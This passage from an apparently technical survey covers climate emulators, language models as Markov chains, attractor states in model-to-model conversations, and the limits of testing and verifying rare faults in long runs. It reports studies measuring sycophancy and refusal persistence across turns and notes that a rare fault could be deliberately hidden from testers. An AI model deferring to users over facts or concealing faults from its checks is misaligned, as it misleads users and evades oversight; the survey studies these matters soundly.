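A model's response to forcing can barely show in a short test. Pantiukhin and colleagues found that changing the carbon dioxide input of ACE2-ERA5 had almost no effect on a 6-hour forecast. But in a related model, holding carbon dioxide fixed removed about 86% of a 20-year trend in the height of the 500-hPa pressure level.

A model can also reproduce past warming for the wrong reason. ACE2.5-ERA5 follows the observed warming closely when given the observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide. McGibbon and colleagues repeated the run with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1940 level and sea temperatures still rising as observed. The warming trend over 1980–2019 fell to about half of ERA5's. That drop is too large to be physical, because a warming ocean should also warm the land. The model apparently uses carbon dioxide as a shortcut to predict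 warming. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together in the training data, so a test with historical forcing cannot reveal the shortcut.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compares AI climate models under a common protocol. According to *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026), the protocol leaves out carbon dioxide because of concerns about overfitting. It tests warmer climates by raising all sea surface temperatures by 2 or 4 K. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, reports that several models reproduced the main features of the historical atmosphere and its response to El Niño, but some underestimated past warming. The models disagreed in the tests with warmer seas, and Pantiukhin and colleagues report that the land even cooled in some cases.

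Nobody has observations of a much warmer climate, so it is hard to know which response is right. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) avoids this problem by using a physical simulator as the truth. Subel and Zanna trained an ocean emulator on a simulation of the pre-industrial climate, then gave it the sunlight, wind and heat flux from a simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit made the seasons different. This is a mild test, because at most 0.01% of the ocean's temperatures and salinities in any region fell outside the training range.

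The emulator captured the pattern of the new seasonal cycle in the upper Pacific, with a correlation of 0.87, but only 66% of its amplitude. Two emulators, each trained and run on its own climate, reproduced the difference almost exactly, so the shortfall came from generalising to a new climate. A network that received only the forcing and not the state of the ocean had a correlation of 0.27, which suggests the emulator had learned some real dynamics. The emulator did much worse on slow changes. Between 200 and 1,000 metres down, the pattern of its average temperature response had a correlation of 0.01 with the truth. Longer runs would probably not help, since the response had stopped improving after about 75 years. The error on test data did not predict which training checkpoints responded well.

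Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, use differences between seasons as a substitute for climate change. They first checked the idea on about 200 small networks that predict monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, networks that did better on a season missing from their training data also tended to do better on 2019–2025 after training on 1979–1988. They then trained 336 models on one season each and tested them on the others. Because some seasons are harder to predict, they divided each error by that of a model trained on the test season. This ratio generally increased with the distance between the distributions of the training and test seasons.

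The 336 models emulate small-scale processes, such as clouds and radiation, that normally run inside a larger simulator. The tests covered single predictions, not rollouts, so they measure how the one-step error grows in unfamiliar conditions but not the resulting long-run error. For surface radiation, a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable parameters was the most robust in other seasons but the least accurate in its training season. Separate networks for clear and cloudy skies, each given only the relevant inputs, were more robust than the other networks and more accurate than the formula in the training season.

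## Language models run on their own output

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Whole texts can also become input, as when a program repeatedly rewrites a document or two models converse. The state of such a system is a piece of text. For an idealised model, it is easy to prove that the text has a unique stationary distribution, but this result gives almost no information about runs of practical length.

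### A Markov chain on sequences of tokens

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. It has a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens, the most it can read at once. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) takes the sequence in the window as the state. Each step adds a token at the end and, once the window is full, drops the token at the start. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state, so the model is a Markov chain.

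The chain has T + T² + … + Tᴷ states. With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, that makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. Each state has two possible successors (010, for example, can become 100 or 101), so 28 of the 196 entries in the transition matrix are non-zero. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, which gives about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states. Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero transition probabilities at about 10⁹⁶³², compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training data.

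### Why the stationary distribution is unique

The proof rests on three premises, including a finite context window and fixed weights. The finite window makes the number of states finite, and every Markov chain with finitely many states has at least one stationary distribution. Fixed weights keep the transition kernel the same at every step.

The third premise is that every token always has a positive probability. The network computes a number z for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. An exponential is never zero, so the premise holds for any τ above zero. The model can therefore write any K tokens, whatever is in the window, and these replace the old text completely. This means the chain can go from any full-length sequence to any other in exactly K steps, so it is irreducible and aperiodic on those sequences.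 The stationary distribution is therefore unique, and the chain converges to it from every prompt.

The theorem describes a model that never stops generating text. Real models have an end-of-text token, and *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models* (Bradley and Vigneaux, 2025) treats texts that end with it as terminating states. If finished texts stay unchanged, each has its own stationary distribution, and the prompt determines which finished texts the model can reach.

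### How common settings break the premises

Suppose a model with tokens 0 and 1 and a window of three has learned to write 1 if the last three tokens have an odd sum and 0 otherwise. At temperature 1, it gives the correct token a probability of 99%. Its unique stationary distribution gives each of the eight three-token sequences a probability of 1/8.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the other token's probability becomes zero. The model then has four separate cycles:

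- 000 repeats forever;
- 111 repeats forever;
- 010 and 101 alternate;
- 001, 011, 110 and 100 follow each other in a loop.

Any model under greedy decoding eventually enters a cycle, because the number of states is finite. Each cycle has its own stationary distribution, and the prompt determines which cycle the model enters.

Truncated sampling can have the same effect. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, only the correct token remains here, so the four cycles return. A larger model usually has several tokens left, so its stationary distribution may still be unique, but the proof no longer applies.

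Tools, memory and users change the state. If a model can search the web, its next state depends on what is on the web that day. A memory file that can grow without limit makes the number of states infinite, so there may be no stationary distribution. In a conversation, the user determines part of the transition kernel, and that part is unknown. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) also matters if it never leaves the context window, because each prompt then defines a different chain.

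### What the convergence bound says about real runs

Zekri and colleagues also prove a rate. After n steps, with n at least K, the probability of any sequence differs from its stationary value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows of new text and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full-length sequence to another in K steps. A longer window weakens the bound in two ways. Each factor of 1 − 2ε takes more tokens to earn, and ε shrinks exponentially with K, since it cannot exceed 1/Tᴷ.

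In the example with 99% accuracy, the least likely sequence requires three wrong tokens in a row, so ε = 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. The true difference falls below 0.01 after about 430 tokens, but the bound takes 6.9 million tokens to do so.

Temperature strongly affects how quickly a model reaches its stationary distribution. Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on a similar sequence of 0s and 1s. The network reached its stationary distribution after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2, but had not reached it after a million steps at 0.2. In the worked example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduces the probability of a wrong token from 1% to about 10⁻¹⁰, so the model leaves its current cycle about once in ten billion tokens.

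For GPT-3, ε is at most 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸, and the bound falls below 0.01 only after more than 10⁹⁶³¹ tokens. (Zekri and colleagues illustrate the bound with ε = 10⁻⁶, which is possible only for a tiny model.) The same limits apply to a model that picks every token uniformly at random, even though such a model reaches its stationary distribution exactly after 2,048 tokens. The theorem therefore gives no useful information about practical runs. With a window of a million tokens, the bound stays at 1 for the first two million tokens, whatever ε is.

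The theorem also does not describe the stationary distribution. Zekri and colleagues suggest that this distribution reflects how often tokens occurred in training. Their small network favoured sequences from its training data, but the proof does not show that a large model would do the same.

### Rephrasing a sentence 500 times

Experiments can study a simpler chain whose state is a single sentence. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had a model rephrase a sentence, then rephrase its own output, and so on for 50 steps. Each call contained only a fixed instruction and the latest sentence, so the process is a Markov chain by design. They used 450 starting sentences from book summaries, film scripts and news, and ran similar experiments in which the model translated a sentence into another language and back.

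Under greedy decoding, the chains soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", so its distribution never converges, like that of the robot that switches state every minute. Llama-3.1-8B started from the same sentence and settled into a different pair.

The chains kept moving for much longer when sampled at temperature 0.7 and p = 0.9. Geng and colleagues extended the rephrasing runs to 500 steps with GPT-4o-mini, and the last two rows of the table cover the final 50 steps.

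| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of different sentences, first 50 steps | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Average number of different sentences, all 500 steps | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Chains that still produced a new sentence | 67% | 66% | 76% |
| Chains with at most three different sentences | 7% | 11% | 5% |

New sentences became rarer over time but kept appearing. This does not prove that the chains were still drifting, because a stationary chain with many rare sentences would also keep producing new ones.

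Geng and colleagues then fitted a transition matrix to the first half of each chain. They gave each frequently visited sentence its own state, about ten per chain, and merged all other sentences into a single state. The median total variation distance between the fitted stationary distribution and the frequencies in the second half was 0.31 to 0.41. The raw frequencies from the first half were closer, at 0.25 to 0.33.

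The fitted distribution was unlikely to outperform the raw frequencies in this comparison. A chain leaves each sentence as often as it arrives there, except at the first and last steps, so the raw frequencies are already almost exactly stationary for the observed transitions. The two distributions differ mainly because Geng and colleagues added ½ to every transition count before fitting.

The distance between the two halves is more informative, and it suggests that 250 steps are too few to estimate the long-run frequencies reliably. Chance accounts for some of this distance, since successive sentences are correlated. Geng and colleagues conclude that the chains had not settled into a stationary regime. Yet in the fitted matrices, the influence of the starting sentence shrinks by at least 30% per step and would be below 1% after 13 steps. The merged state probably explains the conflict, because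 a chain can drift among hundreds of rare sentences without changing state in the fitted model.

GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models in the study date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. In one shorter test, Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o-mini with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, and some sentences still recurred.

### When two copies of a model converse

Conversations between models can also end in similar ways. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic's report on tests before release, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns each between two copies of the model. Each began with a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then expressed gratitude to each other, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with emoji or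 blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average.

Anthropic calls this end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that nobody intentionally trained the model for it. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role. But when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before reaching this state. The end state therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model.

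The long-run behaviour also changes from one model to the next, so a result for one version is poor evidence about its successor. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on several models for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), again with 200 conversations of 30 turns each. For Claude Opus 4.1, 32% of conversations ended in the bliss state, but none did for models from the 4.5 generation onwards. For Claude Opus 4.6, 57% ended in exchanges of single emoji. For Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation.

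Models from other developers have characteristic end points too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and represented the content and style of each reply as a vector of 384 numbers. When a model debated itself, the vectors started in a shared region and moved towards one typical of that model. This also happened when both copies had neutral roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

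Ko and Geiping's numerical measure of separation is less convincing than these plots. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's end points. They take values above 1 as evidence of separate regions, but the ratio exceeds 1 for any two clusters and equals 2 for two identical clusters. Four of their eight models scored below 2.

When different models debated each other, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Where a model ends up when it talks to itself therefore does not determine where it will end up with another partner.

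### Fitting a two-state chain to a conversation

Another approach is to track one behaviour instead of the text. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, generated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and dataset. They labelled each answer by whether it showed a behaviour such as refusing to answer, then counted how often each label followed the other.

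On one set of harmful requests, three open-weight models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after complying. The difference, 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57, is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. Like the delivery robot's factor of 0.6, it multiplies the starting state's remaining influence at each step. If it were 0, the previous label would make no difference. At 0.57, the influence falls below 1% after nine turns.

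The table gives the second eigenvalue for each dataset. The first two result columns are averages over the three models, and the last is for Llama-3.1-8B alone. Hallucination here means any wrong answer, and sycophancy means deferring to the user's confidence or doubt instead of the facts.

| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous label |
|---|---|---|---|
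| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Simhi and colleagues interpret the first column as the influence of a conversation's history on the model. But they had sorted the questions so that neighbours were similar, and a model with no memory would also tend to refuse two similar requests in a row. The last column addresses this by comparing answers to the same questions after different labels. In that comparison, much of the effect for refusals disappears, though some remains on SORRY-Bench. More of the effect remains for sycophancy.

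Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had values between −0.01 and 0.40 on the hallucination and sycophancy datasets. Simhi and colleagues did not test them on refusals, because filters in the developers' systems would have interfered.

### What coarse-graining assumes

Replacing a text with a label is a form of coarse-graining. The labels form a Markov chain from every starting point only if all texts with the same label have the same probability of moving to any given label. Real conversations rarely meet this condition. Simhi and colleagues found that labels from two and three turns back still affected the next one, which a two-state chain does not allow.

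Pooling different conversations can also make answers appear to depend on earlier ones when they don't. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests in half of all conversations and 10% in the other half, and within each conversation every answer is independent of the previous ones. In the pooled data, a refusal follows a refusal 82% of the time and follows compliance 18% of the time, so the second eigenvalue is 0.64. The fitted chain predicts that the correlation between the first answer and later ones will almost vanish after 20 turns, but it never fades because the type of conversation doesn't change.

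If the chain were right, the difference over two turns would be 0.64² = 0.41, but in the data it would still be 0.64.

Some properties can be estimated without such an assumption. Anyone can run many independent conversations from specified prompts and count how many have a given label at turn 30. With 200 conversations, a share of 55% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and if a label never appears, its true rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Comparing different prompts at the same turn shows whether the prompt still affects the label, although the texts can differ even when the labels agree. These estimates apply only to the tested model, prompts and number of turns, and they depend on accurate labelling.

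Predicting the share at turn 1,000 is harder, because it requires the fitted chain to hold far beyond the data.

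## What finite data and computation cannot certify in high dimension

Extrapolating from turn 30 of a conversation to turn 1,000 assumes that nothing new happens in between, and no finite test can fully justify that assumption. Suppose two models are identical except that one leaves its normal regime with probability p at each step and never returns, like the robot model with a trap off the map. Until the faulty model leaves, its states have the same distribution as the other model's, so no statistical test on data from that period can tell the two apart.

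With p = 10⁻⁷, a run of a million steps has a 9.5% chance of containing the exit. A test that wrongly rejects the good model 5% of the time can therefore reject the bad one at most 14% of the time. Ruling out the fault takes about 30 million steps, because the chance of seeing no exit in n steps is about e^(−pn), which falls below 5% when n reaches 3/p. A developer can split these steps among many short runs only if the exit is equally likely from the first step onwards. If the fault needs 10,000 steps of slow drift before it can occur, runs of 1,000 steps will never show it.

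Such faults are easy to miss in high dimension because they can depend on a rare combination of values that are each common. Suppose a fault occurs only when seven sensor readings are all among the highest 10% of their values. If the readings are independent, this happens about once in ten million steps, even though each reading is that high about once in ten steps. Test data can therefore cover the full range of every sensor without containing the combination.

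### Estimating the mixing time from one run

Estimates of the mixing time have a similar limit. The influence of the starting state fades over roughly 1/γ steps, where γ is the spectral gap. The gap is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the transition matrix's eigenvalues other than 1. For the delivery robot, it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

In 2015, Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári proved that any method needs at least on the order of d/γ steps, or about 1/γ visits per state on average, to estimate γ to within a constant factor for every reversible chain with d states. Wolfer and Kontorovich later showed that the required number of steps also grows roughly as 1/ε² for a relative error of ε.

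An example shows where the factor d comes from. Take a chain with 1,000 states that stays where it is with probability 99% and otherwise jumps to a state chosen uniformly at random. Its gap is 0.01. If the chain jumps from one of the states with probability 0.5% instead of 1%, the gap roughly halves. A run that has never visited that state provides no information about this change. The chain jumps about once in 100 steps, so it takes about 69,000 steps to have an even chance of visiting a given state, and about 750,000 steps on average to visit them all.

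Dividing each of ten coordinates into ten cells gives 10¹⁰ states, so the bound requires at least on the order of 10¹⁰/γ steps. The bound applies to methods that assume nothing about how the states are related. A method that assumes neighbouring cells behave alike may need much less data, but its estimate then depends on that assumption.

### Deciding convergence from the model's code

A developer who has the model's weights does not have to wait for rare events, because the weights determine every transition probability. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2018) studies how hard it is to estimate a chain's convergence time from a description that determines its transition probabilities. The description is a short program that takes an n-bit state and some random bits and outputs the next state. With n = 100, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states,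 too many to list.

The task is to decide whether the chain is close to stationarity by time t (total variation distance below ¼ − δ) or still far from it at time ct (distance above ¼ + δ), where c ≥ 1. Either answer is acceptable for cases in between. The distance is to the stationary distribution when the start is given, but when the task covers all starts, it is the largest distance between the distributions reached from any two of them.

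| Promise about the chain | Starting states | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| It mixes within t_max steps | one given state | SZK-hard, in AM ∩ coAM |
| It mixes within t_max steps | all | coNP-hard, in coAM |
| It converges, at any speed | all | PSPACE-complete |

A problem is hard for a class if solving it quickly would let us solve every problem in the class quickly. SZK contains the problems with statistical zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker of an answer while revealing almost nothing else. coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Researchers believe that each of these three classes contains problems that cannot be solved in polynomial time. AM and coAM contain the problems with short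 interactive proofs of "yes" and "no" answers respectively, so showing that a problem belongs to either class limits how hard it can be.

In the first two rows, an algorithm counts as fast if its running time is polynomial in t, t_max and the length of the program. The problem in the first row is hard for c up to (t_max/4t) ln(2/(1 + 4δ)). For example, if t_max is 1,000 times t and δ = ⅛, it is hard even when the alternative is that the chain is still far from stationarity after 71t steps. The problem in the second row is hard for c up to ½(¾ − δ)√(t_max/n³)/t. The problem in the third row is hard even for exponentially large c, but there an algorithm counts as fast only if its running time is polynomial in the number of digits in t.

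The first problem amounts to comparing two sample generators. One runs for t steps, and the other runs for much longer than t_max, which gives an almost exact sample from the stationary distribution. Suppose one generator produces uniformly random 100-bit strings and the other produces only half of those strings, with scrambling that hides which half. The total variation distance between them is ½, but a billion samples from either would almost certainly contain no repeats. Someone who cannot undo the scrambling then has no usable evidence for telling the generators apart.

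For the second problem, let each state assign true or false to the n variables of a logical formula. From a state that does not satisfy the formula, the chain jumps to a uniformly random state. From a state that satisfies it, the chain stays put with probability 0.999999 and otherwise jumps in the same way. If no state satisfies the formula, the chain reaches its stationary distribution in one step. If any state satisfies it, convergence from that state takes about a million steps. So deciding whether the chain mixes quickly from every starting state means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, the standard example of a hard problem.

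These theorems rule out a convergence test that is fast and correct for every program, unless common assumptions in complexity theory are false. They do not show that any particular trained network is hard to check. The Gaussian chain in 100 dimensions, for example, has a two-line proof of convergence. The theorems also allow methods that sometimes return "unknown", such as a search for a certificate that may fail. They do not address whether training tends to produce hard cases, although someone who wanted to hide a rare fault could build one on purpose.

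### How far verifiers reach

A certificate can bound the probability of exits too rare for practical tests to reveal. In *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) consider diffusions whose noise vanishes at an equilibrium. If a non-negative function V satisfies LV ≤ 0 wherever V is below c, a run from x₀ stays in that region forever with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. A run starting where V(x₀) = 0.01c therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving. But a solver has to check the inequality throughout the region. Their only example has two variables, and they call high dimension a significant challenge.

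Most work on larger systems leaves out noise and uses a Lyapunov function to prove that runs that start in a certain region converge to an equilibrium, so the long-run distribution is a single point. Proving this is much simpler than verifying an emulator's climate.

In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) compared five methods on linear systems in which every variable affects every other, with a limit of ten minutes per system. Three of the methods combine a neural network with a solver that searches exhaustively for violations.

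| Method | Largest number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Network trained on Zubov's equation, with solver | 2 |
| Input-convex network, with solver | 2 |
| Neural Lyapunov function, with solver | 10 |
| Sums of squares | 20 |
| SCORE (statistical) | 500 |

SCORE estimates the highest rate of change of V in the region, excluding a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium that needs a separate proof. It runs many random searches that climb towards high values with added noise, divides the results into blocks, and keeps the highest value from each. It then fits these maxima with an extreme-value distribution that has a finite upper limit. SCORE accepts V if a confidence bound on that limit is negative.

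The guarantee assumes that the searches have reached their own stationary distribution, and Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on how long this takes. If the joint distribution of the samples is within total variation distance η of the stationary one, the confidence falls by at most η, but η is unknown. In ten dimensions, a peak that spans a tenth of each variable's range fills only 10⁻¹⁰ of the region. The searches could all miss it, and the fitted distribution could still pass a goodness-of-fit test.

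Even if the searches mix, the method has to extrapolate further in high dimension. Near a smooth maximum in N dimensions, the share of samples within z of the highest value is proportional to z^(N/2). Halving the gap between the best sample and the maximum takes twice as many samples in two dimensions but 2²⁵⁰ times as many in 500, so in high dimension the bound depends heavily on the fitted curve.

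The 500-dimensional test was also easy. For a linear system and a quadratic V, the eigenvalues of one 500 × 500 matrix give the exact answer, and a computer can find them in about a second. The test shows that SCORE's computation scales, but not that its answers are reliable for large nonlinear systems. On a two-variable nonlinear oscillator, sums of squares certified 95% of the true region of attraction. Given the same V, SCORE was more cautious and accepted 83%.

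Branch-and-bound methods provide proofs instead. They divide the state space into boxes, bound the relevant quantity in each box, and split any box whose bound is inconclusive. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) tightens the bounds by using the function's curvature as well as its slope. In eight dimensions, doubling the required precision then multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by 16, compared with 256 for bounds based on slope alone, but both factors grow exponentially with the dimension.

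On one graphics card, checking that V falls took 13 seconds for a cart and pole with four state variables, 506 seconds for a planar quadrotor with six, and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. If the time kept growing at the rate it did between six and eight variables, checking a system with twelve would take about five years. Wei and colleagues say that very high-dimensional systems remain a fundamental challenge.

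Computation time depends on how many linear pieces a network has, as well as on dimension. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of polytopes, so their program lists the polytopes and checks them one by one. They prove that deciding whether such a network is a valid Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. Yet training and verifying one for an epidemic model with ten variables took only 77 seconds, because the network had 107 polytopes. A robot arm with four variables and a neural controller needed 3,010 polytopes and took 53 minutes.

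Verifying a fixed number of steps is also difficult. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a branch-and-bound verifier on 12 standard problems with neural controllers and horizons of at most 50 steps. The specification was true in eight of them, and the verifier proved six, the largest of which had six variables. It failed on a quadrotor with 12 variables and on a spacecraft docking problem with only four. Akinwande and colleagues report that their main limitation is enclosing the possible states in boxes aligned with the axes. If each step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, enclosing the result in such a box doubles the area, so after ten steps the box has 1,024 times the true area.

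### Structure that can restore guarantees

Verification can avoid exponential growth in computation if the model is contracting. Suppose a model's next state is f(x) plus random noise that does not depend on x, where f is a neural network. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound L on how much f stretches distances, and a computer can find a usable bound for each layer from its weights, even with thousands of variables. If L is below 1 and the noise has a finite mean size, the model has a unique stationary distribution, and the Wasserstein distance to it is multiplied by at most L at each step. Wei and colleagues build their networks from layers with fixed Lipschitz constants, and the same design could enforce L < 1.

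Showing that L < 1 proves that the model converges, but the model can be accurate only if the real system also contracts. A model with L < 1 cannot reproduce a chaotic system, which stretches small distances, or a system with two stable regimes, which pushes states apart in the region between them.

Symmetry reduces the number of cases to check. Ten robots that can each be in one of ten zones have 10¹⁰ possible arrangements. If the robots are interchangeable, only the number in each zone matters, which leaves 92,378 cases. This reduction requires the environment, the policy and the model all to be unchanged when the robots are swapped. One robot with a worn wheel can invalidate it, unless the verifier has a bound on how much difference the wear makes.

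A large system may also consist of weakly coupled parts. Suppose a model of a building with 100 rooms is run twice with the same noise. Without the influence of neighbouring rooms, the temperature difference between the runs would halve in each room at each step. Each of up to four neighbours adds at most 0.1 times its own difference. The largest difference in any room is then multiplied by at most 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9 at each step, so the model of the whole building contracts. The verifier needs 100 checks with at most five variables each instead of one check with 100 variables.

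These checks must hold for every temperature the neighbours could have. If each neighbour could add 0.15 instead of 0.1, the factor would be 1.1 and the argument would fail, although the building might still converge. Strong coupling can also create slow switching that no room would show on its own. Wei and colleagues list decentralised structure as a direction for future work.

Another option is to verify a few averages instead of the whole distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 independent runs are enough to estimate the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the dimension of the state. For 1,000 such quantities at once, about 53,000 runs are enough. The list of quantities must be fixed before anyone looks at the data, and the model's averages for quantities not on the list can still be wrong. The estimates apply only to the time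 at which the runs stop, so extending them to the infinite future requires a bound on the mixing time.

A certificate for a single long-run average avoids the time limit, but its inequality must still hold at every state. This is easier if V depends on only a few variables and the others have a bounded effect on them.

### Conformal prediction on the invariant measure

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to give a range for its next error. If 99 calibration errors and the next error are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then the next error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error with probability at least 90%. This guarantee holds whatever the dimension of the state, because the method only ranks single numbers.

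States along a run are usually not exchangeable, because their distribution changes and each state depends on the one before. In *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026) therefore take independent calibration states from the real system's invariant measure and observe one step from each. If the run also starts from the invariant measure and the predictor always receives the current true state, a range with 90% coverage for the first prediction has at least 90% coverage for the millionth.

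This guarantee applies to each step separately. If each step fails with probability at most α, we can guarantee only that all k steps succeed with probability at least 1 − kα. With α = 0.01, this lower bound is 90% for ten steps and zero for 100. A 90% guarantee for 1,000 steps needs α = 0.0001 and therefore at least 9,999 calibration samples.

When the predictor runs on its own output, each step multiplies earlier errors by at most the predictor's Lipschitz constant L. If every one-step error stays below the calibrated limit q, the total error never exceeds q/(1 − L) when L is below 1, which is 10q for L = 0.9. For L = 1.1, it can reach 1,164q after 50 steps. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues need a Lipschitz constant only for the predictor, not for the real system. Even when L is below 1, the confidence that every one-step error stays below q falls with each step, so the bound does not extend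 to an infinite run.

The hardest requirement to meet is independent samples from the invariant measure. If they come from one long run, the run has to mix, and even widely spaced states are only approximately independent. If the system switches regimes once in a million steps and the calibration data cover only one regime, the predictor's errors in the other could be much larger. Even with perfect calibration, 90% coverage is an average over states, so the predicted ranges could miss the true value every time in one tenth of cases, such as during storms, and still reach 90% by containing it in all the rest.

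The one-step guarantee also does not verify the model's own stationary distribution, because each prediction starts from a real state. A model could therefore pass even if it has a trap that the real system never enters.
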